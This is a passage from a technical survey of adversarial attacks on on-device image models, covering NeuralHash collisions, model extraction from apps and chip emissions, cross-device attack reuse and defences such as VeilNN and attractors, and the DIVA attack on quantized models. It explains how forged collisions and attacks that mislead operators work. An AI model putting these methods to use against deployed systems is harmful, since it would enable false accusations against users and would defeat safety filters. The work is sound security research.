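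For a customer with 100,000 photographs, the expected number of false matches is λ = 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1. If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least 30 is approximately

P ≈ e^(−λ) · λ³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³

Apple wanted the probability of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. A threshold of 8 would achieve that for this customer. A threshold of 30 achieves it even for a library of 5 million photographs, which fits Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one.

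Errors may not be independent, though. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of early reactions, quotes Sarah Jamie Lewis on burst shots, the near-identical pictures that a phone takes in quick succession. If one of them matches by chance, the others may match too. In the extreme case where all 100,000 photographs came in bursts of ten that always matched or failed together, three falsely matching bursts would be enough to reach 30, and the probability would rise to about one in 6 million. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that nobody outside Apple knows what was in the 100 million test photographs, and that a hash may not treat all kinds of image alike.

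A more basic limitation is that the one-in-a-million rate applies to photographs taken without any regard to NeuralHash. If an attacker can alter a picture so that it matches, its chance of matching is close to 1, and 30 such pictures give 30 matches. For the customer above, raising the threshold from 8 to 30 makes reaching it by accident about 10⁵⁰ times less likely, but an attacker needs only about four times as many pictures.

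### Forced collisions and Apple's reply

Apple published its threat model on 13 August 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Five days later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar released a working copy of NeuralHash extracted from iOS 14.3. According to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Cory Cornelius then constructed a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash.

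Apple replied that the extracted model was a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The company added that a second, non-public algorithm on its servers would check the results once a user passed 30 matches. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Researcher Nicholas Weaver thought attackers could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images until the company built a filter.

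The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the second hash had been part of the original design, because the first specification didn't mention it. He may be right, but the second hash was already in the threat model of 13 August, so Apple did not invent it in response to the collision.

Struppek and colleagues measured how reliably an attacker could force collisions. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and rebuilt it in software that computes gradients. The 96 scores change smoothly with the pixels even though their signs do not, so the gradient methods behind ordinary adversarial examples also work on NeuralHash. The researchers hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for Apple's secret list. They then altered 10,000 other photographs to try to give each one the nearest hash on the dog list, and succeeded with 90.81% of them.

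Most of the altered photographs had patches of colour, some of them conspicuous. The largest change to any pixel value in each photograph averaged about 40 of the 256 brightness levels, whereas Hong and colleagues allowed only 8 in their experiments on device and server models. Choosing among 20,580 target hashes also made the task easier than it would be for somebody who knew only a few. But an attacker doesn't need a 90% success rate, because they can discard the failures and keep the 30 or so photographs that work.

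Attackers would still need real hashes from the list, which Apple encrypted, and a way to get the pictures into the victim's iCloud library. Educated Guesswork predicted that some hashes would eventually leak, because anyone who has a listed image can compute its hash with the extracted model.

### Accidental collisions between faces

NeuralHash also gives some unaltered photographs the same hash. The day after the first forced collision, the computer vision company Roboflow reported in *neuralhash collisions* (2021) that it had searched 1.43 million ImageNet pictures and found two pairs of unrelated images with identical hashes, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode. Roboflow judged this rate, 2 in about a trillion distinct pairs, plausibly consistent with Apple's figures.

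NeuralHash produces false matches much more often for faces than for other pictures. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports 12 collisions between clearly different pictures among 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and no false collisions among the same number of pictures without people. The first collision between faces came after about 2¹⁶ hashes, or roughly 70,000. A good 96-bit hash should need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, to produce one. The exponent is half of 96 because each new hash can collide with any earlier one, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hashes.

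The reason is that the bits of a face's hash are far from random. If bit i equals 1 in a fraction pᵢ of pictures, and the bits are independent, two pictures have the same hash with probability

P = ∏ᵢ [pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²]

Two faces have a 0.5 chance of agreeing on a bit that is 1 half the time, and a 0.68 chance of agreeing on a bit that is 1 in 80% of faces. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. This imbalance alone would reduce the number of hashes needed for a first collision only to about 2⁴³·⁵. The bits also depend on one another, so two faces that agree on some bits are more likely to agree on the rest.

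Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also blurred the faces because they expected blurring to be common in abuse material. The last column of the table gives the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often.

| Pictures | False collisions | Hashes before the first | Equivalent length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No people | 0 | – | – |
| Faces, not blurred | 12 | about 70,000 | 31 bits |
| Lightly blurred | 12 | about 38,000 | 31 bits |
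| Only the face blurred | 6 | about 70,000 | 32 bits |
| Moderately blurred | 126 | about 6,200 | 27 bits |
| Heavily blurred | 270 | about 3,100 | 26 bits |

For unblurred faces, the rate is about one collision per 1.6 billion pairs, roughly 300 times the rate in ImageNet. If Apple's list contained only portraits like these, about 1,600 entries would give each new portrait a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, which was Apple's worst case. This is not an estimate for the planned system, because the real list was presumably more varied and Apple's test against NCMEC's collection found far fewer errors. But it supports Open Privacy's objection, because it shows that the error rate depends on what the photographs show.

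Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's projections also have limits. They estimate that in a set of 100 million unblurred faces, about 5% would share a hash with a different picture. This estimate includes collisions with any other photograph in the set, whereas Apple would have compared each photograph only with its list and required 30 matches in one account. They acknowledge that the threshold and the later checks could greatly reduce false reports. They also had no access to real abuse material, and their celebrity portraits were mostly frontal and not very diverse.

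Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all their results, acknowledged the issues and said it was investigating solutions. They also tested a revised NeuralHash that appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. It again produced 12 false collisions for unblurred faces and many more than before for blurred ones.

### What the secret second model adds

Attackers would have had no access to the second hash's gradients or outputs. Someone uploading a photo to Apple's server would have learned only what eventually happened to their account, so query attacks would have been useless. An attacker could only have made images that fooled NeuralHash and hoped that they transferred to the second hash.

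Adversarial examples often transfer between closely related models, so a larger version of NeuralHash would have been a poor choice for the server. According to Educated Guesswork, two images with the same NeuralHash must be unlikely to share the second hash. If the second hash were just a scrambled version of the first, the two codes would look different, but every NeuralHash collision would also be a collision in the second hash.

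Suppose an attacker plants 30 forged images. If each has a 1% chance of passing the second hash, probably none will pass. If the two models make similar mistakes and the chance is 90%, about 27 will pass, and only the human reviewers can prevent a false report against the victim. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish statistics on the overlap between the two hashes, which it could have done without revealing how the second one works.

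A different design may not guarantee independent errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses no neural network, and found 1 false near-match among the same celebrity faces at a strict setting and 32 at a looser one. These separate totals don't show whether the same pairs fail under both hashes, which is what matters for a second check.

The defence would also fail if the second model leaked. Attackers could then optimise an image against both models, although Roboflow considered it unclear how hard it would be to fool both with one image that also looked genuine to the reviewers. Keeping the model secret might have been difficult because Apple did not have the illegal images. A child safety organisation would presumably have had to compute their second hashes, which would have required Apple to share the algorithm or its weights.

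The second hash also could not correct a bad entry in the database. If two organisations had submitted the same harmless picture, by mistake or under pressure, a copy of it would be a genuine match under both hashes. Apple relied on its reviewers to catch such errors.

Struppek and colleagues point out that a check on the server normally also reduces privacy, because the provider has to be able to read the images. Apple's vouchers would have limited its access to low-resolution copies of matching photographs in accounts past the threshold. Customers would have had to trust an algorithm that they could not inspect. But because it could only reject matches that NeuralHash had already made, it would have required much less trust than a secret algorithm that could flag photographs on its own.

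Apple announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled the plan. NeuralHash remains on its devices, so researchers have been able to test it for five years, though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Apple has not disclosed its purpose. The second hash never checked a customer's photographs under the plan, and nobody outside Apple seems to have tested it. Using a separate, secret model was a sensible answer to forged matches, but the evidence that Apple's version would have worked is Apple's own description of it.

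## The same model on every device: extraction and reuse of attacks

One extracted copy of NeuralHash let researchers study the model on every Apple device that ran the same version. Ordinary apps have the same weakness. An app store sends every customer the same package, so any neural network in it has identical weights on every phone. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, extract the model and compute its gradients in private. This gives them white-box access to the model used on every other phone with that version of the app, without needing access to those phones.

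Suppose a messaging app uses an on-device model to hide scam images. An attacker who extracts the model can alter an image until the model lets it through, then send it to a million users. Adversarial examples transfer unreliably between different models, but here every phone runs the same model, which gives the same answer to the same file. Small differences remain if the phones' chips round numbers differently or if the image reaches the victim through a camera. Updating the app helps only briefly, because the attacker also receives the new version.

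In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack, where a node is a single device. They argue that most defences have been tested only against attackers who don't have an exact copy of the target model. The extracted model may also help attackers target the provider's cloud model, but this section covers attacks on other end devices.

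### How often outsiders can recover a model

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Among the apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 41% did not protect their models. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing models from compiled programs, Sun and colleagues could extract 66% of the protected models. If so, outsiders could recover the models of about 80% of these apps (41% plus two thirds of the remaining 59%). Sun and colleagues also found that some developers had put the same encrypted model into several apps, so breaking the weakest app exposed the model in all of them.

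Attackers may not need a model's exact weights. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, compared the models in Android apps with public ones on TensorFlow Hub, a library of pre-trained networks. They used the most similar public models to prepare attacks on 10 real apps, and all 10 attacks succeeded. Developers had often only fine-tuned a public network, so its weaknesses remained in the app. *Smart App Attack* (2022) tested reuse between devices and, according to a summary by Yuyang Zhang and colleagues, found that adversarial examples made on one opened device easily fooled the same app's model on others.

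Later counts are larger. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report extracting 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. A tool called DeMistify also reuses the services that an app builds around its model, and it worked for 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. These figures don't give a reliable rate for 2026, because the 41% and 66% describe apps that are now at least six years old, and a count of extracted models doesn't show how many others could not be extracted.

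The models that Apple builds into its operating systems take more effort to extract. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) describes hundreds on each device that sort text messages, rank contacts and analyse every photo in the library. Their file format is undocumented, and extracting them in bulk requires either a firmware image (the file that installs the operating system) or a jailbroken device (one with Apple's restrictions removed). But an attacker has to do this only once per version, and doesn't need a phone if they have a firmware image. The models are also worth attacking because strangers can send them input in a message or a picture, and other parts of the system treat their outputs as correct.

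### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

Software can hide a model's file and its scores, but the chip's power use and electromagnetic field still vary slightly with the numbers it processes. In a common simplified picture, a byte with seven bits set to 1 takes a little more energy to process than a byte with one. A probe near the chip records these variations as a trace. The differences are tiny compared with the noise, so an attacker usually needs many traces.

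The attack works best if the attacker can first practise on an identical device that they fully control, and mass production makes one easy to buy. They run known values through it and estimate how likely each value is to produce each trace. Then they record a trace from the protected device and look for the value that best fits it.

Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to recover a classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before choosing one. Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns each score zᵢ into a probability:

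pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The softmax step converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into 67%, 24% and 9%. A device that displays only "cat" hides the other scores, but an attacker who can read them from the chip's emissions can estimate the gradient through queries, as with a cloud model that reports its scores. Coqueret and colleagues attacked the softmax step because nearly all classifiers use it, whatever the design of their earlier layers. They demonstrated the attack on a microcontroller running an 8-bit quantized network.

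Recovering the weights is harder. Batina and colleagues extracted the architecture and weights of small networks in this way, but Coqueret and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether the method works on large, realistic ones. The need for laboratory equipment and physical access also rules out many attackers. Where every device runs the same model, though, attackers need physical access only to a device they have bought.

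### Why defences fail against an identical copy

Yuyang Zhang and colleagues tested existing defences on a small network. Adversarial training and randomization both gave some protection when the attacker did not have the target's copy, but failed when the attacker had an identical one. In that case, only retraining each copy with different settings still helped.

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but an attacker who extracts the hardened network can still compute its gradients and search for the errors that remain. They don't have to guess how the defence works, because they have the defended model.

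A randomized network adds random noise to its layers, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. The attacker responds by running the extracted copy many times and looking for a change that works on average:

maximize E_r[ L(θ, r, x + δ, y) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where r is the random noise and E_r is the average over it. In the cross-device tests, a randomized network stopped at most 5.19% of attacks. When the attacker could repeat the attempt, this fell to 1.23% after five attempts and 0.78% after ten.

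Adversarial training scored 0% at every attack strength, which seems too low. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues still classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly in 2017, even though the attacker had their weights. The 0% probably comes from how Yuyang Zhang and colleagues calculate the score. They make adversarial examples on one device and count how many fool the others. If they count only examples that worked on the first device, identical copies of a network must score 0% however well they are trained. Adversarial training can still reduce the number of images that work, but each of those works on every device.

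### How VeilNN alters each copy

Yuyang Zhang and colleagues propose VeilNN, which gives every user a differently altered model when the app is distributed. It first adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel. For example, two added neurons might output a and 2a, and the next layer might multiply these by 2 and −1. Their total contribution is 2a − 2a = 0, so the model's answers stay the same.

VeilNN then rearranges the layers. It can insert layers that together leave their input unchanged, split a layer of 100 neurons into parallel branches of 60 and 40, or merge two unrelated layers into one. In tests on four kinds of network, splitting layers changed the structure most.

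None of these changes can stop a reused attack by itself. If two models give the same answer to every input, an image that fools one fools the other, however different their code looks. The protection has to come from another step, in which VeilNN changes the weights enough to move the boundaries between classes. It writes a layer's weight matrix W as a product, known as the singular value decomposition:

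W = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V describe directions in the data, and Σ is a list of singular values, which say how strongly the layer stretches the data in each direction. VeilNN keeps U and V and adds random noise Δ to the singular values, so device k receives

Wₖ = U (Σ + Δₖ) Vᵀ

A singular value of 10 might become 10.6 on one phone and 9.5 on another. The extra neurons and rearranged layers are meant to make this noise hard to find and remove.

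The paper also gives a mathematical argument that the success rate on a second device is at most a constant times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the best attack directions on the two devices. It computes the cosine from the singular values:

cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √( tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²) )

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the altered singular values, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The argument assumes that the noise is small. But if no singular value changes by more than 10%, cos θ can't fall below (1 − 0.1²)/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.98. The two attack directions would be almost identical and the bound would guarantee hardly any protection, so the evidence for VeilNN has to come from the experiments. If it works, it must be because the changes are larger than the argument assumes, or because their effects build up through the layers.

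### About half of the attacks still succeed

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images and networks from small ones to a vision transformer. In VeilNN, α sets the strength of the alteration. With α between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that Yuyang Zhang and colleagues consider best, an average of 49.19% of the reused attacks failed. The failure rate was highest for FGSM (57.71%) and lowest for PGD (43.74%), with three other attacks in between.

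The paper sometimes calls the 49.19% a reduction in attack success, which is accurate only if every attack succeeded before. Either way, about half of the attacks still work. The paper gives a best result of 81.19% but doesn't identify the attack, network or setting that produced it, so a developer can learn little from it about what to expect.

Retraining came fairly close to VeilNN in the share of attacks it blocked. As the attacker was allowed to make larger changes, VeilNN's share fell from 56.92% to 35.29% and retraining's from 44.29% to 29.83%. VeilNN's lead shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 5, both well short of the improvement of more than 33% over existing defences that the paper's abstract reports. VeilNN's main advantage is that it doesn't have to train a new model for every customer.

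VeilNN lowered accuracy by an average of 3.29% in the recommended range, compared with 0.10% for the randomized network. If these are percentage points, a model that had been right 95% of the time would make about two thirds more mistakes. The added neurons and layers must use some time and memory, but the paper gives no figures for either.

Attacks built from one device's copy of the model, at α = 0.6, fooled other devices 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for attacks built from the unaltered original. The developer therefore has to keep the original secret. Any app that shipped it before adopting VeilNN has already exposed it and would first need a newly trained model.

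### An attacker who collects several copies

An attacker with several phones can try more images. If each image has a 45.51% chance of fooling the victim and the chances are independent, at least one of three images from three different copies succeeds 84% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because a photograph that is hard to attack on one copy is likely to be hard to attack on the others. The attacker also needs more than one try, which a spammer has but someone trying to get through a locked door might not.

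They could also average the copies' weights. If a singular value is 10.6, 9.5 and 10.2 on three phones, the average is 10.1, close to the original 10. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so ten copies remove about two thirds of it. Yuyang Zhang and colleagues rearrange the layers to prevent someone from reconstructing the original weights by comparing copies statistically, but they don't report how success changes with the number of copies.

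However much rearranging the layers changes the copies' internal structures, an attacker can still average their answers. Jiyi Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this on a related defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. They consider a company that sells a model to many customers, for instance inside cars. A malicious owner probes the model in their own car and then alters a road sign that other cars will pass.

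Their best defence combines each customer's model with "attractors". A small extra component generated from a secret number adds steep artificial bumps to the classifier's scores. The attacker's search follows the nearest bump and ends at an image that fools only that copy. A version that needs less computation mixes the scores of the classes in a different random order for each customer. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for three attacks that see only the predicted class.

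| How the copies differ | Accuracy | Successful attacks that also fool another copy | Extra cost per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate training | 96.3% | 5.5–27.0% | 3,800 seconds of training, 78 MB of storage |
| Mixed class scores | 94.0% | 20.5–34.0% | Practically none |
| Attractors | 94.5% | 2.5–9.2% | 2 KB of storage, 0.4 ms per answer |
| Separate training and attractors | – | 2.5–5.3% | Both of the above |

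Training a separate copy of the model for each of a million customers would take about 120 years on one of the graphics processors used in the test, and the copies would fill 78 terabytes. Attractors would need 2 gigabytes and would lengthen each answer from 3.5 to 3.9 milliseconds.

Separate training blocked at least 73% of attacks here and only 30% to 44% in the VeilNN tests, probably because the attacks were different. A boundary attack, one of the three used here, looks for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, so it stops just past the boundary between two classes. A slight shift of that boundary makes the attack fail on another copy. PGD pushes the image as far as the limit on changes allows, which leaves more margin for such a shift.

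Jiyi Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker average several copies and keep only images that fooled all of them. Success on a new copy rose roughly in line with the number of copies held. Two years later, three of them explained the rise in *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023). Each copy has its own artificial weak spots as well as those it inherited from the original model. An image that fools eight copies at once is more likely to exploit an inherited weakness, which every copy shares.

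Their improved version makes the attractors strong when the model rates two classes about equally likely, weak when its confidence is moderate, and strong when its confidence is very high. The averaging attack's success rate then levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. With fixed attractors it kept rising, and they expect it to reach 100% eventually. The success rate of a second attack, which walks randomly along the boundary, was still rising slowly at the largest number of copies tested (10 on CIFAR-10), and they couldn't tell whether it would level off too. The method works partly by making the search go in circles, so a better search might succeed more often.

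Attractors suit a model whose weights are hidden, because an attacker who extracts the whole program can delete the extra component and recover the original classifier. VeilNN mixes its changes into the weights, which should make them harder to remove, but its protection is much weaker to begin with, since an attacker who holds a single copy already succeeds 46% of the time. The most important missing test of VeilNN is an attack using copies from several devices, since phones are cheap and extra app accounts cost even less.

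### Hiding the model or switching between several

Encrypting the model file is the precaution that requires the least computation. The app decrypts the file when it loads the model, and predictions then run at normal speed. But the key and the decrypted weights both have to be on the attacker's own phone at some point, which is why so many of the encrypted models in the 2020 study were recoverable.

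Code obfuscation disguises a model's structure while keeping the model usable. ModelObfuscator does this for TensorFlow Lite models, and CustomDLCoder turns the model into ordinary program code. In tests by Yuyang Zhang and colleagues, both tools prevented some kinds of extraction but not cross-device attacks. Researchers are also working on reversing the compilation of models into programs, as in *NeuroDeX*, so this disguise may not last.

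Microcontrollers have fewer options. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey in which Huckelberry and colleagues found adversarial training and hardware locks on memory practical for these chips, but obfuscation and masking too demanding. Masking mixes random numbers into a calculation so that its emissions reveal less. It is the standard defence against side channels, so some of the devices that are easiest to open and probe are left without it.

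A service can also switch among models so that the attacker doesn't know which one will classify a given input. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a large model in the cloud and distilled it into six small ones, penalizing similarity between their gradients. Each small model ran on its own Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When a user submitted a picture, the device sent it to an edge server, which chose one of the six models at random to classify it.

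The server sets the probabilities by treating the contest as a game in which it commits to a mixture of models and the attacker responds with the surrogate that works best against that mixture. If every request is an attack, the six probabilities are 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.31. When the paper's PGD results are weighted by these probabilities, each of the attacker's three best surrogates succeeds 58% to 59% of the time, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing among them. If the server had always used its best single model, the attacker's best surrogate would have succeeded 69% of the time. With a stronger transfer attack, Qian and colleagues measured success rates of 58.91% against the switching system and 71.26% against one of its models alone.

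The gain is modest and depends on the attacker not having the models. If a company spread six models evenly over its customers' devices, an attacker opening devices at random would need about 15 on average to collect all six, and could then look for images that fool most of them. Every picture also has to leave the user's device, which gives up much of the privacy and speed that justified local processing. Qian and colleagues don't report the added delay.

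A trusted execution environment protects the weights much better than ordinary encryption, because the phone decrypts the model only inside that environment. But Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that many studies have found ways around this isolation, and the chip's emissions may still reveal the scores.

Even perfect isolation would leave identical copies exposed, because a device's owner can still submit pictures and see the answers. In Jiyi Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks that used only the predicted class fooled the attacker's own undefended CIFAR-10 copy on 96% to 97% of images. One of these attacks could use up to 125,000 queries per image. At 20 milliseconds per answer, that many queries would take about 42 minutes on the attacker's own phone, where no cloud provider can notice, and the finished image works on every phone with the same model. The isolated program could limit queries,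 but a strict limit might annoy heavy users of the app.

Isolating only some of the layers saves time but is risky for a fine-tuned public model, because an attacker may be able to identify the public original from the visible layers and use it to make a good guess at the hidden ones. *No Privacy Left Outside*, a 2024 conference paper, examines the security of this partial shielding and proposes a defence called TEESlice. Huang and colleagues list a follow-up paper on TEESlice, which is designed to protect against attackers who have the pre-trained model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that breaks another protection, ArrowCloak, by exploiting low-rank structure, meaning that a few patterns are enough to rebuild a large table of numbers.

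Isolation and different copies work better together than separately. Isolation keeps the owner from deleting the attractors or averaging the weights, and the differences between copies keep an image found by repeated querying from working on every copy. Jiyi Zhang and colleagues assume this combination for models in customers' hands, but they measured the attractors' 0.4-millisecond delay on a data-centre graphics processor, and the delay could be considerably longer inside a phone's isolated processor.

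## Images that fool the compressed model but not the original

Compression, unlike VeilNN and attractors, makes copies of a model differ unintentionally. Hao and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can exploit these differences. Their attack, DIVA, alters an image so that the compressed model on a phone or camera misclassifies it while the full-precision original in the cloud still classifies it correctly. An engineer who later tests the image on the original therefore doesn't see the error.

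### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Hao and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit versions on 30,000 photographs.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8-bit | Only the original right | Only the 8-bit version right | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
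| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The drop in accuracy understates how much quantization changes the model's answers, because the images it corrects offset many of those it spoils. For ResNet50, quantization spoiled 1,510 of 30,000 images and corrected 925, so accuracy fell by about 2%. The two models disagreed on all 2,435 of these images, about four times the net loss. This count leaves out images that both models get wrong in different ways, so their answers probably differ even more often.

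Rounding a model's weights to compress it slightly moves the boundaries between classes. A few ordinary photographs lie between an old boundary and the new one. The DIVA attack alters other photographs so that they also fall between the two, where the compressed model misclassifies them but the original does not.

### An objective with two models

An ordinary attack tries only to make one model wrong. DIVA looks for a change δ to the image x, whose correct label is y, that solves

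maximize p_original(y | x + δ) − c · p_device(y | x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term is the probability that the original model assigns to the correct label, and raising it keeps that model's prediction correct. The second term is the same probability from the device's model. It is subtracted, so the attacker increases the objective by lowering it. A larger c puts more weight on fooling the device's model relative to keeping the original correct. Hao and colleagues normally used c = 1 and solved the problem with PGD steps.

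Suppose a classifier gives an input (a, b) the score 1.4a − 0.6b, and a positive score means "cat". Quantization, exaggerated here, rounds the weights to 1 and −1, so the compressed model on the device computes a − b. Both models convert a score s into a probability of "cat" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−20s)). The input is (0.10, 0.05), and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.1.

| Input | Original: score, probability | Device: score, probability | Difference |
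| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered: (0.10, 0.05) | 0.11, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Attack on the device alone: (0.00, 0.15) | −0.09, 0.14 | −0.15, 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attack on the difference: (0.10, 0.15) | 0.05, 0.73 | −0.05, 0.27 | 0.46 |

The attack that targets only the device's model lowers that model's score as far as possible and crosses both models' boundaries. Changing only the second number crosses the boundary of the device's model but not the original's. With c = 1, DIVA maximizes the quantity in the last column, so it selects the second attack.

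In one example, both models correctly classified a photograph of a pineapple with at least 98.5% confidence. After the attack, the 8-bit ResNet50 classified it as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2% confidence, while the original model still classified it as a pineapple with 76.1% confidence.

### Success with and without the two models

The main tests used photographs that all the relevant models classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels. An attack succeeded only if the device's model misclassified the altered photograph while the original model still classified it correctly.

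| Attack and what the attacker holds | Success on 8-bit models |
| --- | --- |
| DIVA, both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA, only the device's model | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA, neither model | 30.3–77.2% |
| PGD, only the device's model | 30.2–50.9% |

The middle case is the most realistic, since an attacker can buy the phone but can't easily reach the server. The attacker trains a full-precision network to imitate the device's model, reversing the usual direction of distillation, and uses it as a stand-in for the original. The attacker then runs DIVA on the device's model and the stand-in. An attacker with neither model has to build two stand-ins, and the small differences between them may not match those between the real models.

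The result for the middle case may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Hao and colleagues fine-tuned their originals from public ImageNet networks and started the stand-ins from the same public weights where they could. An attacker would have this advantage against the many apps built on public networks. A stand-in for a model that a company trained from scratch would probably be less accurate.

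When the attacker had both models, DIVA, which tries to preserve the original's answer, fooled the device on 95.1% to 97.0% of images, only slightly less than PGD's 98.4% to 98.7%. PGD scores badly in the table because its images often fool the original too. They still fooled the original far less often than in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where PGD images from quantized copies transferred almost perfectly. One likely reason is that Hao and colleagues trained their models further while simulating the rounding, which changes the weights beyond the rounding itself.

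The pruned networks, a third of their original size, differed from the originals more than the quantized ones did, disagreeing on 17.1% to 33.5% of images. DIVA succeeded against them at least 97.8% of the time. PGD also did much better than on quantized models, because many of its images failed to fool the original even though PGD does not try to avoid fooling it.

A face-recognition test came closer to a real product. The original network recognised 150 public figures with 99.4% accuracy, and its 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version with 99.0%. An attacker with both models succeeded on 98% of the pictures. In one, the device identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognised Cage with 93.4%. Choosing the false identity was much harder. In a test on ten people, the attacker could steer the error towards an average of only 8.3 of the 150 identities.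 The attack is therefore a greater danger to a camera that should recognise a banned visitor than to a lock that opens for one particular person. The researchers altered image files, but a pattern worn in front of a camera would also have to work despite changes in light, angle and distance.

### Why the cloud model misleads the operator

Developers usually validate and debug with the original model because there are too many compressed versions to check each one. Hao and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that its models ran on tens of thousands of types of phone and tablet, with more than 2,000 kinds of chip. One original might have thousands of compressed versions, and some phones still run old versions.

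Suppose a shop reports that its camera failed to recognise someone. An engineer runs the saved picture through the original model, gets the right name, and so looks for the fault in the camera or the network connection. To find the real cause, the engineer would have to run the picture on the exact version the camera used.

The operator could instead run both models on every picture and treat disagreement as a warning. But ResNet50 and its 8-bit version disagreed on about 8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If one picture in 10,000 is an attack, that rule raises about 800 false alarms for each real one. The difference in the models' confidence is more informative. Their confidence in the correct label differed by an average of 7.9 percentage points on unaltered pictures and by 56.6 to 72.4 points on those altered by DIVA. An alarm for large differences would catch many of these attacks,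 but Hao and colleagues didn't test one, and an attacker who knew about it could aim for a smaller difference. Running both models would also require sending the pictures off the device.

DIVA threatens devices that act without consulting the cloud, and operators who investigate errors afterwards. It has no effect on a service that always acts on the cloud's answer.

Adversarial training of the original model reduced DIVA's success against a quantized ResNet50 to 12.8% with c = 5, compared with 10.5% for PGD. A better choice of c raised DIVA's lead to 10.1%. But the device's model still classified only about 22% of the attacked images correctly. Most attacks that fooled it now fooled the original too, so the training made attacks easier to notice but did not make the device safe. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together,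 leaving DIVA fewer inputs on which the models disagree.

### What 8-bit rounding does to an attack

Quantization usually rounds the numbers passing through a network as well as its weights. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, the network stores 0.52 as 0.5. Adding 0.02 gives 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, so the change disappears. Adding 0.04 gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the stored value changes by 0.1. Rounding therefore removes some small changes and enlarges others. This fits the finding in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, 2021) that quantization can help or harm a network depending on the strength of the attack.

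Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured the effect on three networks small enough for microcontrollers, one each for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, detecting people and recognising coffee plant diseases. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on adversarial examples made on its full-precision version. Without an attack, both versions were right about 88% of the time.

| Attack | Full-precision accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
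| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that works | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, minimizing the total change | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, limiting the largest change to any pixel | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks | 7.1% | 9.8% |

Most attacks that stop just past the decision boundary fail after rounding, but those that go further still work. An attacker who knows that the device uses 8 bits therefore has good reason to choose one that goes further.

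Rounding also makes an attack harder to compute. As an input changes gradually, a quantized network's output changes in steps. The gradient is zero along each step and undefined at each jump between steps, an effect called gradient masking. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by slightly changing the CIFAR-10 inputs, 70% of the estimates were zero for the full-precision network and 88% for the 8-bit one.

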